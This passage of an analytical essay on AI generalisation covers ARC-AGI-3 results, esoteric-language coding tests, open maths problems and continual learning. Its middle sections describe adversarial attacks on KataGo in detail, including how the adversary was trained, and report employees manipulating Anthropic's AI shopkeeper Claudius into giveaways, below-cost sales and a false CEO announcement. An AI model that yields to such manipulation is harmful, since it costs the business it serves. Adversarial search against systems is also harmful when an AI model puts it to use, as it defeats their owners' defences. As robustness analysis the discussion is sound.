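Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reports that when the test appeared, Chollet said rapid improvement on it would be real progress towards AGI. His statement deserves some weight because he made it before the results and couldn't have fitted it to them. OpenAI's launch announcement quotes Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize as saying that Astra had also become more efficient at learning to solve new environments.

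The design of the private games supports them. Researchers at Duke University built a harness around a few public games. With it, Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 per cent on a variant of one public game and zero on another game. Without it, the model scored zero on both. So a strategy written for some of the games is of little use in others, and Astra did well on almost all the private ones.

Training on a huge variety of games is different from writing a strategy for three of them. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format became public and hasn't explained the jump. Anthropic could have paid people to play similar games and label the useful moves, then rewarded the model for exploring and working out rules. This would be legitimate training and wouldn't require access to the private games.

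The best outside evidence comes from Witness, a private set of interactive puzzle games run by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 scored 43.4, level with Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5, and its gain over Opus 4.8 was much smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before its first move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on data from the genre.

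A model that knows a game's rules before it moves has recognised the game, as one would expect from training coverage. Kamradt replied that the failure on the unusual game might be a fluke. Opus 4.8 also beat Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games despite being far behind overall. Ning later clarified that Opus 5 had improved on Witness overall, though much less than on ARC-AGI-3.

Opus 5's gain probably came from both better learning ability and practice on similar games. Practice alone should hardly have improved its results on Witness, yet they did improve. The gain there was smaller than on the other set of games, which suggests that practice also contributed, unless Witness is simply harder. For Astra, ARC Prize's analysis of the results does not cover which games, if any, OpenAI used in training, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the rise from 30 to 62.7 per cent is due to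 coverage.

The two explanations also overlap, because practice on many games may make a model better at learning the next one. No company has published a comparison of versions of a model trained with and without such games.

ARC Prize limited the games to ideas that people have from early childhood, such as objects, symmetry, gravity and creatures with goals. It left out words, numbers and cultural symbols so that nobody would need special knowledge. That makes the comparison with people fair, but it also means that the games test only new combinations of familiar ideas and never require a new concept. ARC Prize says that Astra's result isn't proof of AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals and the real world often doesn't.

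### Unfamiliar programming languages

Programming offers another way to separate a problem from its training coverage, because one can pose the same exercise in a common language and in a very rare one. Sharma and Chopra (2026), in *EsoLang-Bench*, used 80 exercises and five deliberately strange languages. Brainfuck has eight commands that move along a row of memory cells and change the numbers in them. In Whitespace, only spaces, tabs and line breaks count, and a Shakespeare program looks like a play.

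Public code in these languages is scarce. The code-sharing site GitHub has about 685,000 projects tagged Python, but only 2,028 tagged Brainfuck and 11 tagged Shakespeare. Companies also have no commercial reason to build practice tasks for these languages.

The best models solved all 80 exercises in Python or JavaScript. In the rare languages, the highest score was 11.2 per cent, although the prompt included full documentation. GPT-5.4 achieved that score in Befunge-98, which arranges commands on a two-dimensional grid, with up to five attempts and error messages between them. No model solved any exercise in Whitespace. Adding three solved examples to the prompt raised scores by only 0.8 percentage points on average.

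A few months later, new results undercut what had looked like strong evidence that models can't do without coverage. In *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026) gave models the same exercises in four of the five languages, with a workspace where they could save files and run programs as often as they liked. GPT-5.4, the same model as before, now solved 99.7 per cent.

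The strongest models largely avoided writing in the unfamiliar languages. They wrote Python programs that generated the Brainfuck code. In one exercise, Claude Opus 4.6 first wrote 1,884 characters of Brainfuck by hand and failed. It then tried an approach nobody had suggested, writing a Python program that generated 24,500 characters of Brainfuck, which passed every test.

When Sharma and colleagues banned the trick, scores fell sharply. Together, the two papers show what GPT-5.4 gained from each kind of help with Brainfuck:

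| Conditions | Exercises solved, out of 80 |
|---|---|
| Up to five attempts, with error messages | 5 |
| Unlimited test runs, writing Brainfuck directly | 29 |
| Unlimited test runs, Python allowed | 79 |

The setups differ in other details, so the steps are only approximate, but most of the gain came from turning a task that training hadn't covered into one that it had. GPT-5.4 faced a new combination of two familiar things, the exercises and the idea of generating code. A human programmer might well do the same. Astra behaved similarly on ARC-AGI-3 when ARC Prize let it run code in a separate trial. For a maze with moving guards, it wrote one program to find routes, another for combat and a third to predict the patrols.

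This kind of translation needs something familiar to translate into and quick, exact feedback, which a code interpreter can easily provide. The method would probably work well for a company's internal programming language, but not for the company's unwritten rules about which customers to humour.

Other models can then use what one model has worked out. Sharma and colleagues collected general-purpose Python helpers from the strong models' sessions, leaving out any solved exercises, and gave them to weaker models. In Brainfuck, Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from solving 12 exercises to 64 and GPT-5.4 mini from 5 to 53, but Claude Haiku 4.5 only from 4 to 7. A written description of the strategy barely helped any of them. So a model with fixed weights can save part of what it learned as a file, and its developer can give that file to every copy.

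The tests also suggest that coverage can hide differences in learning ability. The six models that Sharma and colleagues compared scored within 6.6 percentage points of one another on SWE-bench Verified, which tests repairs to well-known Python projects, but differed by up to 88 points in the unfamiliar languages. An employer comparing the models' scores on common tasks would learn little about how each would handle an uncommon one.

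### Open problems in mathematics

In March, ARC Prize named two conditions under which reasoning models can automate a field: the model's training covers enough of the field's knowledge, and its answers can be checked exactly. Mathematics meets both unusually well. It also has many unsolved problems, whose solutions a model can't have memorised.

But an open problem may not need a new concept. It may be open because no one who knew both of the necessary techniques looked at it, or because a solution exists and has been forgotten. Sharma and Chopra cite a January 2026 study in which Gemini worked through 700 problems listed as open from the mathematician Paul Erdős's collection. The study addressed 13 of them. Five solutions seemed to be new, and the other eight were already in the literature. Finding those eight was useful, but that success came from coverage.

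Epoch AI's FrontierMath Erdős set, which consists of 68 open problems, is a more controlled test. Under a fixed budget, GPT-6 Astra solved two, about 3 per cent. With so few successes, the true rate could be anywhere from below 1 per cent to about 10 per cent. Most mathematicians would probably solve none of the 68 in a comparable time, so this is not a poor result. The success rate doesn't show what the two solutions required, which is the more interesting question.

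OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem about networks. The conjecture is that in any network that stays connected when any one link is cut, some collection of loops uses every link exactly twice. The same model scored 7.8 per cent on games that ordinary people can finish in a few minutes. Part of the contrast is due to the harness, as OpenAI argues. Familiarity may explain another part. The conjecture is much harder than the games for people, but it may be more familiar to a heavily trained model, because the training data includes a great deal about networks and nothing about games that ARC Prize invented last year.

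In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. Many include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI warns that results without such a proof could contain errors, so those should count as claims until mathematicians have checked them. A Lean proof removes nearly all doubt about the logic, but a person still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the claim in the manuscript. Calculating a success rate would also require knowing how many problems the model attempted.

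A proof's correctness doesn't show how novel it is either. A valid proof may be a long and ingenious combination of known methods, or it may introduce an idea that other mathematicians later use. So far, the manuscripts and the Erdős results are evidence that these systems can combine known methods in new ways, at a level few people reach. Specialists would need some time to recognise any new concept in them, as they do with human work.

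### From a question to a paper

Most research lacks the precise question and clear test of success that open mathematics problems have. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two machine learning papers. The papers were unpublished, so the agents couldn't have read the answers.

The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the original authors rejected both of the resulting papers. A further run on one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same result.

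The engineering in such a project mostly consists of new instances, since every machine learning experiment involves loading data, training a model and comparing results. Deciding which experiment would answer the question is closer to a new combination, and choosing well takes judgement that a grader can't easily score. The coverage argument predicts this pattern. However, two papers are a very small sample, and researchers who have spent months on a question may be reluctant to accept anyone else's answer. Newer models might also do better. The study is good evidence that being able to run experiments isn't enough to produce research that experts accept, but it can't show how far models are from that standard.

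### How often people need a new concept

No model has clearly succeeded with a new concept on any of these tests. ARC Prize writes that only humans are capable of open-ended innovation and discovery. This may still be true of humanity as a whole, but very few individuals come up with a concept that their teachers lacked. Natural selection and Shannon's measure of information are famous partly because such ideas are so rare. A typical doctoral thesis applies known methods to an unanswered question. If a system had to invent concepts to match people, nearly all working people would fail the same test.

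People learn concepts that someone else invented far more often than they invent their own. Students do it when they first study calculus, and engineers do it when their field adopts a new theory. A textbook, some exercises and a few months are usually enough. The tests in this section barely measure that ability. ARC-AGI-3 excludes unfamiliar concepts by design, the strange programming languages still have memory and loops, and the open problems use definitions that mathematicians have written about for decades.

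Running Byrnes's linear algebra experiment would test this directly. A cheaper test would be to wait for a new branch of mathematics or science, give its first textbook to a model trained before the field emerged, and compare the model's answers to the exercises with those of students reading the same book.

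## What happens when an opponent looks for the gaps?

ARC-AGI-3 tests models on games that none of them should have practised, but it doesn't target the weaknesses of any particular model. An opponent, such as a dishonest customer or a rival trader, does target them, and can keep trying until something works, then do it again the next day.

This makes a system's average performance a poor guide. Two ways of scoring a system show why:

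average-case performance = sum over situations of [ how often it arises × success rate in it ]

worst-case performance = lowest success rate in any situation an opponent can bring about

Suppose a system succeeds in every situation except one, where it always fails, and that situation makes up one in a million ordinary requests. The system succeeds on 99.9999 per cent of ordinary requests, but its worst-case success rate is zero. A firm with 10,000 ordinary requests a day would see a failure about once every 100 days, while an opponent who knew the situation could cause one with every request. Training on that situation would raise coverage by only 0.0001 percentage points, so a developer who covered tasks in order of frequency would reach it near the end.

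The danger of a gap in training coverage depends on how easily an opponent can find it and how thoroughly a developer can close it. The board game Go provides unusually detailed evidence on both.

### Beating KataGo with bad play

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19 by 19 grid. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and a player captures an enemy group by filling every empty point next to it.

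KataGo is a free Go program whose 2022 version had learned from 56.6 million games against itself. Someone who played ten games a day for 50 years would play about 180,000. KataGo's neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search then explores how the game might continue. Search length is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions examined. KataGo plays like a weak professional without search, but better than any person with more than about 128 visits per move.

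Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program, the adversary, to find KataGo's weaknesses:

1. The adversary starts with random weights and plays against a frozen copy of KataGo.
2. It learns only from its own moves, since it has to beat KataGo and not imitate it.
3. When it looks ahead, it uses KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.
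4. It starts against early, weak versions and moves on to stronger ones as it wins more often.

For this, an attacker must be able to run KataGo's network on chosen positions, but doesn't need to see the weights.

A game of Go ends when both players pass. The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing while behind on points, even though KataGo's network estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5 per cent. The trick worked in 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo without search, and training the adversary took only 0.13 per cent as much computation as training KataGo. When Wang and colleagues added a hand-written rule that stopped KataGo from passing while passing could still change the result, the adversary lost every game.

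They then ran the same search against the patched program and found a different weakness. The new adversary builds a small group, lures KataGo into surrounding it with a ring of stones, and then surrounds the ring. KataGo could still save its stones, for example by capturing the small group inside, but it plays elsewhere until it is too late. Its estimated chance of winning usually stays above 99 per cent for most of the game, and often collapses only one move before the capture.

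This adversary won all 1,048 games against the patched KataGo playing without search. Against the unpatched version, the adversary won 97 per cent of games at 4,096 visits and 72 per cent at 10 million visits, a setting at which KataGo takes over an hour per move on a powerful home computer. In five decisive positions from lost games, KataGo still chose a losing move after a billion visits.

The adversary had played about a million games, less than 2 per cent of KataGo's total. Its training still took 14 per cent as much computation as KataGo's, because many of its games were against versions of KataGo that searched deeply.

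Yet the adversary is so bad at Go that amateurs beat it. People had used KataGo heavily since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited either weakness, and watching KataGo beat strong players would never have revealed them.

### A person learns the trick

One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the ring strategy by studying the adversary's games. Without computer help, the expert won 14 of 15 games against a strong KataGo bot that someone else ran on a public server. The expert then gave the bot nine extra stones at the start and still won. With that advantage, a human professional would beat practically any opponent.

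In July 2026, the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo by two games to one. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that Shin received a two-stone head start, and that some analysts had thought he might need as many as six. Shin needed extra stones to compete, whereas the expert who knew the trick could give away nine. This comparison is rough because the programs and playing conditions differed.

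Other people have used the ring strategy against several more Go programs, including FineArt, which its owner, Tencent, keeps private. Secrecy therefore gives limited protection if attackers can practise on a similar system.

### Why so many games left a gap

Wang and colleagues suspect that play against the adversary looked very different from KataGo's games against itself. The games that used the passing trick support this. Near the end of those games, KataGo's prediction of the final score was typically wrong by about 220 points, while the adversary's much smaller network was wrong by about 2. A network can evidently learn to judge such positions if it trains on enough of them. KataGo had plenty of training data, but the data covered this kind of play poorly.

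KataGo's developer, David Wu, suggested another explanation for the ring. The network may evaluate whether a group is safe by a local method that works for most groups but fails for large rings. If KataGo only lacked examples, some training on rings should fix the problem, but if it had learned a faulty method, training might fix only the kinds of ring it was trained on.

### Three attempts at a defence

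Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences, each time training new adversaries against the defended program.

The first was Wu's own. Since December 2022, he has started a small share of KataGo's practice games (0.08 per cent at first, later a few tenths of a per cent) from positions where a ring attack is under way. KataGo soon learned to beat the original adversary, but new adversaries found a variant of the ring attack and an unrelated "gift" attack. In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly lets its opponent capture two stones, and a rule against repeating earlier positions then stops it from capturing one back. KataGo had trained with that rule, and its network receives a signal marking the moves the rule forbids. In February 2024, Wu added positions from both attacks. Tseng and colleagues then trained another adversary, which beat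 the May 2024 version with a larger ring.

The second defence alternated attack and defence for nine rounds. In each round, the program played 18 per cent of its practice games against the latest adversary. The final program beat all the adversaries from earlier rounds, losing only a few per cent of games, but it was still vulnerable to the adversary from the last round and to new ones trained separately.

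The third defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small patches of the board, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. If the convolutional design had caused the weakness, the transformer should have been immune. But it lost 2.5 per cent of games to the original adversary, which had not been trained against it, and far more to a retrained one.

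| Defended program | New adversary | Visits per move | Adversary's wins | Adversary's training computation, relative to the program's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| After nine rounds | Last-round ring | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
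| After nine rounds | Separately trained ring | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| After nine rounds | Separately trained ring | 4,096 | 4% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The last percentage is so high because the transformer had little training, so that row says little about how cheap the attack was.

A flaw in the training method explains these results better than a shortage of examples. The new rings differed from the old ones in details that hardly matter to a human defender, such as the size of the group inside, but practice on some rings didn't reliably protect the program against others. Since changing the network didn't help, Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play. A program that practises against itself faces an opponent with the same blind spots, which is unlikely to exploit its mistakes.

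The tests only covered KataGo versions up to May 2024, so they don't show how today's version would do. Later work on other games suggests a similar conclusion. In *When Actions Disappear* (2026), an attacker could remove some of a player's options in small games such as Leduc, a simplified form of poker. Practising with options removed at random reduced the damage by about a quarter in one version of the defence and not at all in another. Random variety in training was a poor substitute for practice against the choices an attacker would make.

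### How a person repairs the same mistake

A teacher could explain the defence to a beginner in one sentence: when your ring is in danger, capture the stones inside it first. Tseng and colleagues say that novices can easily learn this and that amateurs can defend against the attacks almost every time. KataGo had about 17 months of extra training in which at least 800 of every million practice games started from such positions, but it still lost most of its games to the new ring attack.

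Part of the difference is that a person can use an explanation, while KataGo can learn only from games. But people also understand why the advice works, so they can apply it to a ring of a different size.

Shin's match is weaker evidence of quick human repair. After losing the first game on a Friday, he said that KataGo's unusual second move had made a month of preparation useless, according to Son's *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*. He won on Sunday and again on Tuesday, but KataGo opened both of those games differently, so his wins don't show that he had found an answer to the move.

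### An AI shopkeeper

Unlike KataGo, a language model can read a warning. Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs got some idea of how much that helps in early 2025, when they put Claude Sonnet 3.7, nicknamed Claudius, in charge of stock, prices and customer messages at a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The customers were mostly Anthropic employees, who immediately tried to make it misbehave.

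Claudius refused requests for harmful items but was easy to talk into bad deals. It handed out discount codes, let other customers use those discounts too, and gave away goods ranging from a bag of crisps to a tungsten cube. It also sold metal cubes for less than it had paid. When an employee pointed out that nearly all its customers were getting the staff discount, Claudius announced that it would stop offering discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

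Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase, in which Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. Claudius could always see what each item had cost, and it could request payment before ordering. Its instructions required it to check prices and delivery times before making an offer. Anthropic also added an AI manager called Seymour Cash. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared, and Anthropic thinks the compulsory checks were among the most useful changes.

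After Seymour arrived as manager, discounts fell by about 80 per cent and giveaways by half. But Seymour approved about eight requests for lenient treatment for every one it refused. It also tripled refunds and doubled store credits, both of which gave up the whole price. Anthropic notes that Seymour and Claudius ran on the same underlying model and shared many weaknesses. KataGo's training had a similar limitation because it practised against itself.

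Claudius remained easy to manipulate. One employee claimed, without evidence, that a department had voted to name the manager "Big Dawg". When someone then suggested changing the name to "Big Mihir", Claudius announced that an employee called Mihir had been elected chief executive. Claudius and Seymour were also ready to agree a fixed price for onions to be delivered months later, until someone told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts.

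Sales improved partly because the customers became easier to deal with. Anthropic says its employees had tired of pressing for discounts and moved on to other tricks. It later let Wall Street Journal reporters test the setups from both phases, and the reporters found new ways to get free goods. A shop's profits can therefore rise because fewer people are trying to fool the shopkeeper, even if the shopkeeper is no harder to fool.

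Neither phase tested how much training coverage could help, because Anthropic hadn't trained a model specifically for shopkeeping. Anthropic suspects that training Claude to be helpful caused many of the bad deals. The model had learned to please the person asking, which is usually right for an assistant but loses money for a shop.

### People are fooled too

Human shopkeepers also fall for fraud, so it would be unfair to demand that an AI system never does. Tseng and colleagues propose a more useful standard called human robustness. They imagine an observer who knows everything and picks a moment for a person of ordinary skill to take over from the system. The system isn't human-robust if that person would consistently and deliberately do much better, without the benefit of hindsight.

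KataGo fails this test, because an amateur who took over at the right moment would save the ring. Claudius's record is mixed. An ordinary shopkeeper wouldn't repeatedly sell cubes below cost or let a naming contest decide who runs the business. But few shopkeepers would know about the onion law, so that mistake doesn't count against Claudius in the same way.

People are also protected because an attacker cannot practise on copies of them, which has little to do with their intelligence. The adversary practised for about a million games against copies of KataGo, which did not adapt to its tricks or remember them from earlier games. People may have equally strange weaknesses, but a fraudster cannot search for an accountant's by practising on a million copies of the accountant. An employer choosing between a person and a model should still count this as a real advantage for the person, because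 a trick that works on one copy of a model will probably work on the others.

### Putting opponents into training

Training against opponents did help KataGo. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack took little compute, and that finding a new attack sometimes became harder. At 4,096 visits, one new adversary won only 4 per cent of games after the nine rounds, while the original adversary had won 97 per cent against the undefended program. They think that training on a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program fully robust.

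Building that collection takes a lot of computation. Over the nine rounds, training the adversaries took 18 times as much as training the defender. The hardened program also lost about two-thirds of its games to the KataGo version it started from, so the extra protection seems to have made it somewhat weaker in ordinary play.

An attacker can spend much less by building on earlier work. The adversary that beat the May 2024 KataGo started from an older adversary and needed only about 293 more days of processor time, which comes to about $7,300 at an assumed $25 a day. That would deter someone who stood to gain a few dollars, but not someone attacking a trading system that handles millions. A developer may therefore not need to remove every weakness, as long as finding one costs more than an attacker could gain from it.

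*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that finds situations where game-playing agents fail and doesn't need to train an adversary first. By making weaknesses easier to find, it could help defenders collect more attacks for training, but it could also help attackers.

Other training methods might also do better than self-play. Some programs for poker and the board game Stratego look for an equilibrium strategy, which no opponent can exploit in the long run. Tseng and colleagues suggest trying such methods in Go, or training a program against a varied population of opponents.

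Most commercial settings would be harder to defend than Go, where an opponent has a limited number of legal moves and the program's only goal is to win. A customer can tell a shopkeeper any story, and the shopkeeper has to be helpful while refusing bad deals. An attacker needs to find only one route that the defender hasn't blocked. *Position* (2025), a paper on defending neural networks, describes a cycle in which researchers block one kind of attack and others find a way around the defense.

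### Watching and patching from the centre

A company can watch all its copies at once and send them all the same fix. This is an advantage over a chain of shops, which has to warn each employee separately.

In Go, central patches reliably stopped the attacks they were made for. The rule about passing stopped the first trick completely, but the same search then found the ring. The rule also created a new weakness. In some positions, whoever moves first in a corner loses stones, so both players should leave it alone. The patched KataGo often wasn't allowed to pass, so it had to play there, and another adversary learned to set up such positions.

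Monitoring also needs a warning sign, which the system itself may not provide. KataGo's estimated chance of winning stayed high until the ring was almost lost, so it was no use as a warning. A separate program could detect rings, but someone would first have to know that rings were dangerous.

A business may eventually discover from its accounts a problem that the model missed. The cost depends on how fast the trick spreads. If each use loses the company $50, and 10,000 customers read about the trick online and use it in the two days before a patch, the company loses $500,000. Human clerks would probably vary more in how they responded to the same story.

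The company can also limit the damage from any trick. Anthropic never gave Claudius access to a payment system, so a person had to check each purchase. A checkout that blocks every sale below cost would have stopped the loss-making cube deals, whatever story the customer told. It would also block some sensible sales, such as clearing old stock, so the shop would still need someone authorized to approve those.

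## What happens when the world changes after training?

A model's training coverage can shrink even if nobody changes the model, because its tasks change. A government alters a tax form, a software company renames a menu, or customers start to want something that nobody sold a year ago. People usually adjust to such changes while they work. A model with fixed weights has to get the new information from outside its weights, or its developer has to train a successor.

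### Three kinds of change

Sometimes only the mix of tasks changes. Suppose a model gets 99 per cent of routine requests right and 60 per cent of unusual ones. If 5 per cent of requests are unusual, its success rate is:

0.95 × 99% + 0.05 × 60% ≈ 97%

If the share of unusual cases rises to 30 per cent, the same model succeeds only about 87 per cent of the time. The San Francisco power cut was this kind of change, because it suddenly made dark traffic lights common for Waymo's cars. Developers can handle such a change fairly easily, because they already have the training material and only need to train the model more on the cases that have become common.

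Other changes alter the correct answer but not the task. This can matter a lot in forecasting, where the right probability for an event changes with the news. The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it didn't). Lower is better, and always answering 50 per cent scores 0.25. According to accelxr's *Automated Oracle*, a system called AIA Forecaster scored 0.100 on questions from live prediction markets when it could search the web and 0.361 when it couldn't. Without search, it was confidently wrong so often that it would have scored better by answering 50 per cent every time. Some of the gain from search may have come from finding other people's forecasts, including the market's own odds.

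The third possibility is a task that didn't exist when training ended. The economist David Autor and colleagues estimated that about 60 per cent of US workers in 2018 had job titles that did not exist in 1940. If the older titles lost the same proportion of employment in each of those 78 years, the rate was about 1.2 per cent a year (0.988^78 ≈ 0.39). At that rate, only about one worker in 80 would have had a job title too new to appear in a model's year-old training data.

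However, job titles are a poor guide to tasks. A social media manager has a new title but mostly combines familiar work, such as writing, photography and answering complaints. The title "accountant" existed in 1940, but accountants now spend the day using software that didn't exist then. New tasks are also at a disadvantage compared with the other changes, because a developer can't collect examples of a task until somebody is doing it. The first people to do the task have to learn it without examples, and a model that needs thousands of examples must wait until those people have produced enough.

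### How quickly a model goes out of date

For changes that retraining can fix, the question is whether developers retrain fast enough. Over short periods:

share of tasks out of date ≈ share of tasks that change per year × age of the training data in years

If 10 per cent of tasks change each year and the training data is six months old, about 5 per cent of tasks are out of date. A job made up of 20 such tasks then has a 36 per cent chance of being wholly unaffected (0.95^20). The result depends heavily on both inputs:

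| Age of training data | Jobs unaffected if 2% of tasks change a year | Jobs unaffected if 10% change |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 82% | 36% |
| 12 months | 67% | 12% |
| 18 months | 54% | 4% |
| 24 months | 44% | 1% |

Both rates of change are invented, and nobody seems to have measured the real rate. The table also assumes that changes affect tasks independently. A new tax law changes many of an accountant's tasks at once and none of a translator's, so in practice more jobs would have no changed tasks, and the others would have more of them.

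Models differ a lot in how old their training data is at release. According to OpenAI's developer documentation, GPT-5.1, released in November 2025, had training data that ended in September 2024. GPT-5.2 came out a month later with data up to August 2025. The newest training data was more than 13 months old when GPT-5.1 was released, and a little over three months old when GPT-5.2 was released.

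While a model is in use, its data keeps ageing until the next release:

average age in use = gap at release + half the time between releases

If developers release a new model every six months, each with training data that ends six months before release, the knowledge of the model in use is nine months old on average. Releasing a model every three months would reduce that to seven and a half months, while halving the gap between the end of the data and release would reduce it to six, so developers gain more by shortening the gap. Either way, they have to recheck old skills before each release, as Waymo found when a software update made its cars drive past school buses.

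But a model may still succeed at an outdated task if it gets the new information, just as a person would have to be told about a new tax rate. Suppose search or a document supplied in the session fixes nine out of ten outdated tasks. The share of tasks still wrong falls from 5 per cent to 0.5 per cent, and the chance that a 20-task job is unaffected rises from 36 to 90 per cent. An employer who can keep a model supplied with current documents may need to worry much less about its age.

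### Looking up what has changed

Supplying a change in the session works well when the change fits into a few sentences. For example, a model that can already fill in a tax return only needs the new rate. This works less well when the change is long or complicated, as the low scores on CL-bench suggest. The model also has to detect that something has changed. If it is highly confident in the old rate, it may never look up the new one.

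Models can also write notes for themselves. Infinite Faculty's *What are the real problems of continual learning?* says that most chat services now keep some kind of written memory about their users. But a model can consult only the notes and retrieved documents that fit in its context, so someone or something has to choose which to include.

Patel doubts that notes can teach skills at all. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, he compares using them to teaching the saxophone by having one beginner try the instrument, write down what went wrong and hand the notes to another beginner. The comparison is convincing for skills that people can't put into words. But some skills can be written down as working software, like the Python helpers that strong models passed on to weaker ones in the tests with strange programming languages.

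*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tests how well systems learn from a series of related tasks. It is unrelated to CL-bench. It covers six kinds of work, including software engineering, poker, sales forecasting and studies of disease. In each, the tasks share something the system can discover, such as an opponent's habits or the layout of a program.

*Beyond Static Intelligence* (Asawa, 2026) describes a task in which a system answers questions about an unfamiliar database. At first the system needs many queries to find out what the tables contain, but by the tenth question it should need far fewer. Then some columns disappear, others get new names, and the data format changes, so the system has to work out which of its earlier lessons still apply. Most companies eventually face this situation, where the task is familiar but the correct answers have changed.

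To separate learning from existing ability, the test runs every system twice:

gain = score when the system keeps its memory − score when its memory is wiped after each task

A strong model that scores 80 with or without memory has a gain of zero. A weaker one that scores 50 without memory and 62 with it has a gain of 12, although its total is lower.

The simplest method, leaving all the earlier experience in the context, gave the best results. It beat more expensive systems designed to manage memory, even after allowing for cost. Some systems failed to retain what they had learned. In the sales task, a model predicted too high, corrected itself and predicted too low, then went back to the original high figure instead of trying something in between. Other systems failed to update, including one in a disease study that read its own notes on how to define the patient groups but wrongly treated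 them as belonging to another study.

Asawa accepts that the tasks were only medium-length, and that longer ones might overload a method that never discards anything. *Continual Learning Exam* (October 2026) tests eleven versions of frontier models on a long sequence of office-style tasks, with files and applications that keep their state from one task to the next. The models' weights stay frozen, so any lasting improvement has to come from what the surrounding software saves.

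### What it costs to remember everything

Some researchers hope that a long enough context will make further training unnecessary. Employers often say that new staff aren't worth their pay for the first six months. If the context could hold six months of work experience, a model might never need to change its weights to learn a job.

Patel's objection is about memory. To use earlier material, a model stores a set of numbers for every token it has read, known as the key-value cache. For Llama 3 70B, a model that Meta released in 2024, the size is easy to work out. Each of the model's 80 layers stores two lists of 1,024 numbers per token, and each number takes two bytes:

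80 × 2 × 1,024 × 2 = 327,680 bytes, or 320 kilobytes per token

Its weights hold far less for each token of training. They consist of 70 billion numbers of 16 bits each, and the model trained on 15 trillion tokens:

(70 billion × 16) / 15 trillion ≈ 0.075 bits per token

Patel calculates that the model stores about 35 million times as much per token in context as it does in its weights. An employee who takes in 2,000 words an hour for 40 hours a week would reach about 2 million words in six months. At one token per word, the cache for those words would occupy about 680 gigabytes, nearly five times as much as the model's weights. Each job would need its own cache, whereas all users can share the same weights. Video would take up far more space, since Patel estimates that an hour of it takes about a million tokens, which would add roughly 330 gigabytes.

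The cache keeps a detailed record of every token, including repetitions and irrelevant remarks, while training keeps mainly what helped predict many different texts. The 35 million figure therefore doesn't measure how much more the model learns in context. Engineers have also found ways to shrink the cache, by compressing it or by having the model use only parts of it. Patel thinks such methods will help and doesn't see model design as the main obstacle. But he argues that a memory that grows with every sentence can't be the whole answer, and that people learn a job partly by forgetting the details and keeping the lessons.

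### Learning from users while in service

The alternative is to keep changing the weights after release. Cursor, which makes a code editor, does this with Tab, its model for suggesting a programmer's next edit. Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day and learns from which suggestions programmers accept. Cursor has also trained Composer, its model for longer coding tasks, on data from real use, updating it as often as every five hours.

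Such a system can deal quickly with a change that affects many users. If a popular code library renames a function, thousands of programmers will reject the old name on the same day, and the next update can correct it. A change inside one company generates much less data. A company with 50 programmers who each generate 1,000 requests a day would need 8,000 days, or about 22 years, to produce as much data as Tab receives from all its users in one day.

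Patel bases his case for sample efficiency on this difference. Much of what makes an employee useful is specific to one workplace, such as how the organisation fits together, whom to ask for help, and how its projects usually go wrong. A person may learn a great deal in a week there, but a week doesn't supply enough data to train a model by current methods. Pooling data from many firms wouldn't help either, because what has to be learned differs from firm to firm. This is why the successful online systems have all learned one shared objective from a very large number of users.

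Patel's argument holds for anything a model must learn through its weights. It is weaker for knowledge that someone can write down, such as a list of whom to ask for help, which fits easily in a memory file. So the size of the problem depends on how much workplace knowledge can't be written down, like how to play the saxophone, and Patel doesn't measure that.

### Moving a week's lessons into the weights

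On-policy self-distillation is one proposal for learning more from a small amount of experience. It relies on the fact that a model can learn quickly within a session, even though its weights learn slowly. In outline:

1. The model works with a user for some time and builds up a long context.
2. The developer makes two copies. The teacher keeps the context, and the student starts without it.
3. The student attempts a task and writes its own answer.
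4. At each word of that answer, the developer compares the student's probabilities for the next word with the teacher's.
5. Training adjusts the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's.
6. Once the student behaves like the teacher, the developer can discard the context.

"On-policy" means that the student practises on its own answers instead of copying the teacher's. A common way to measure the difference at each word is:

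difference = sum over possible next words of [ student's probability × ln( student's probability / teacher's probability ) ]

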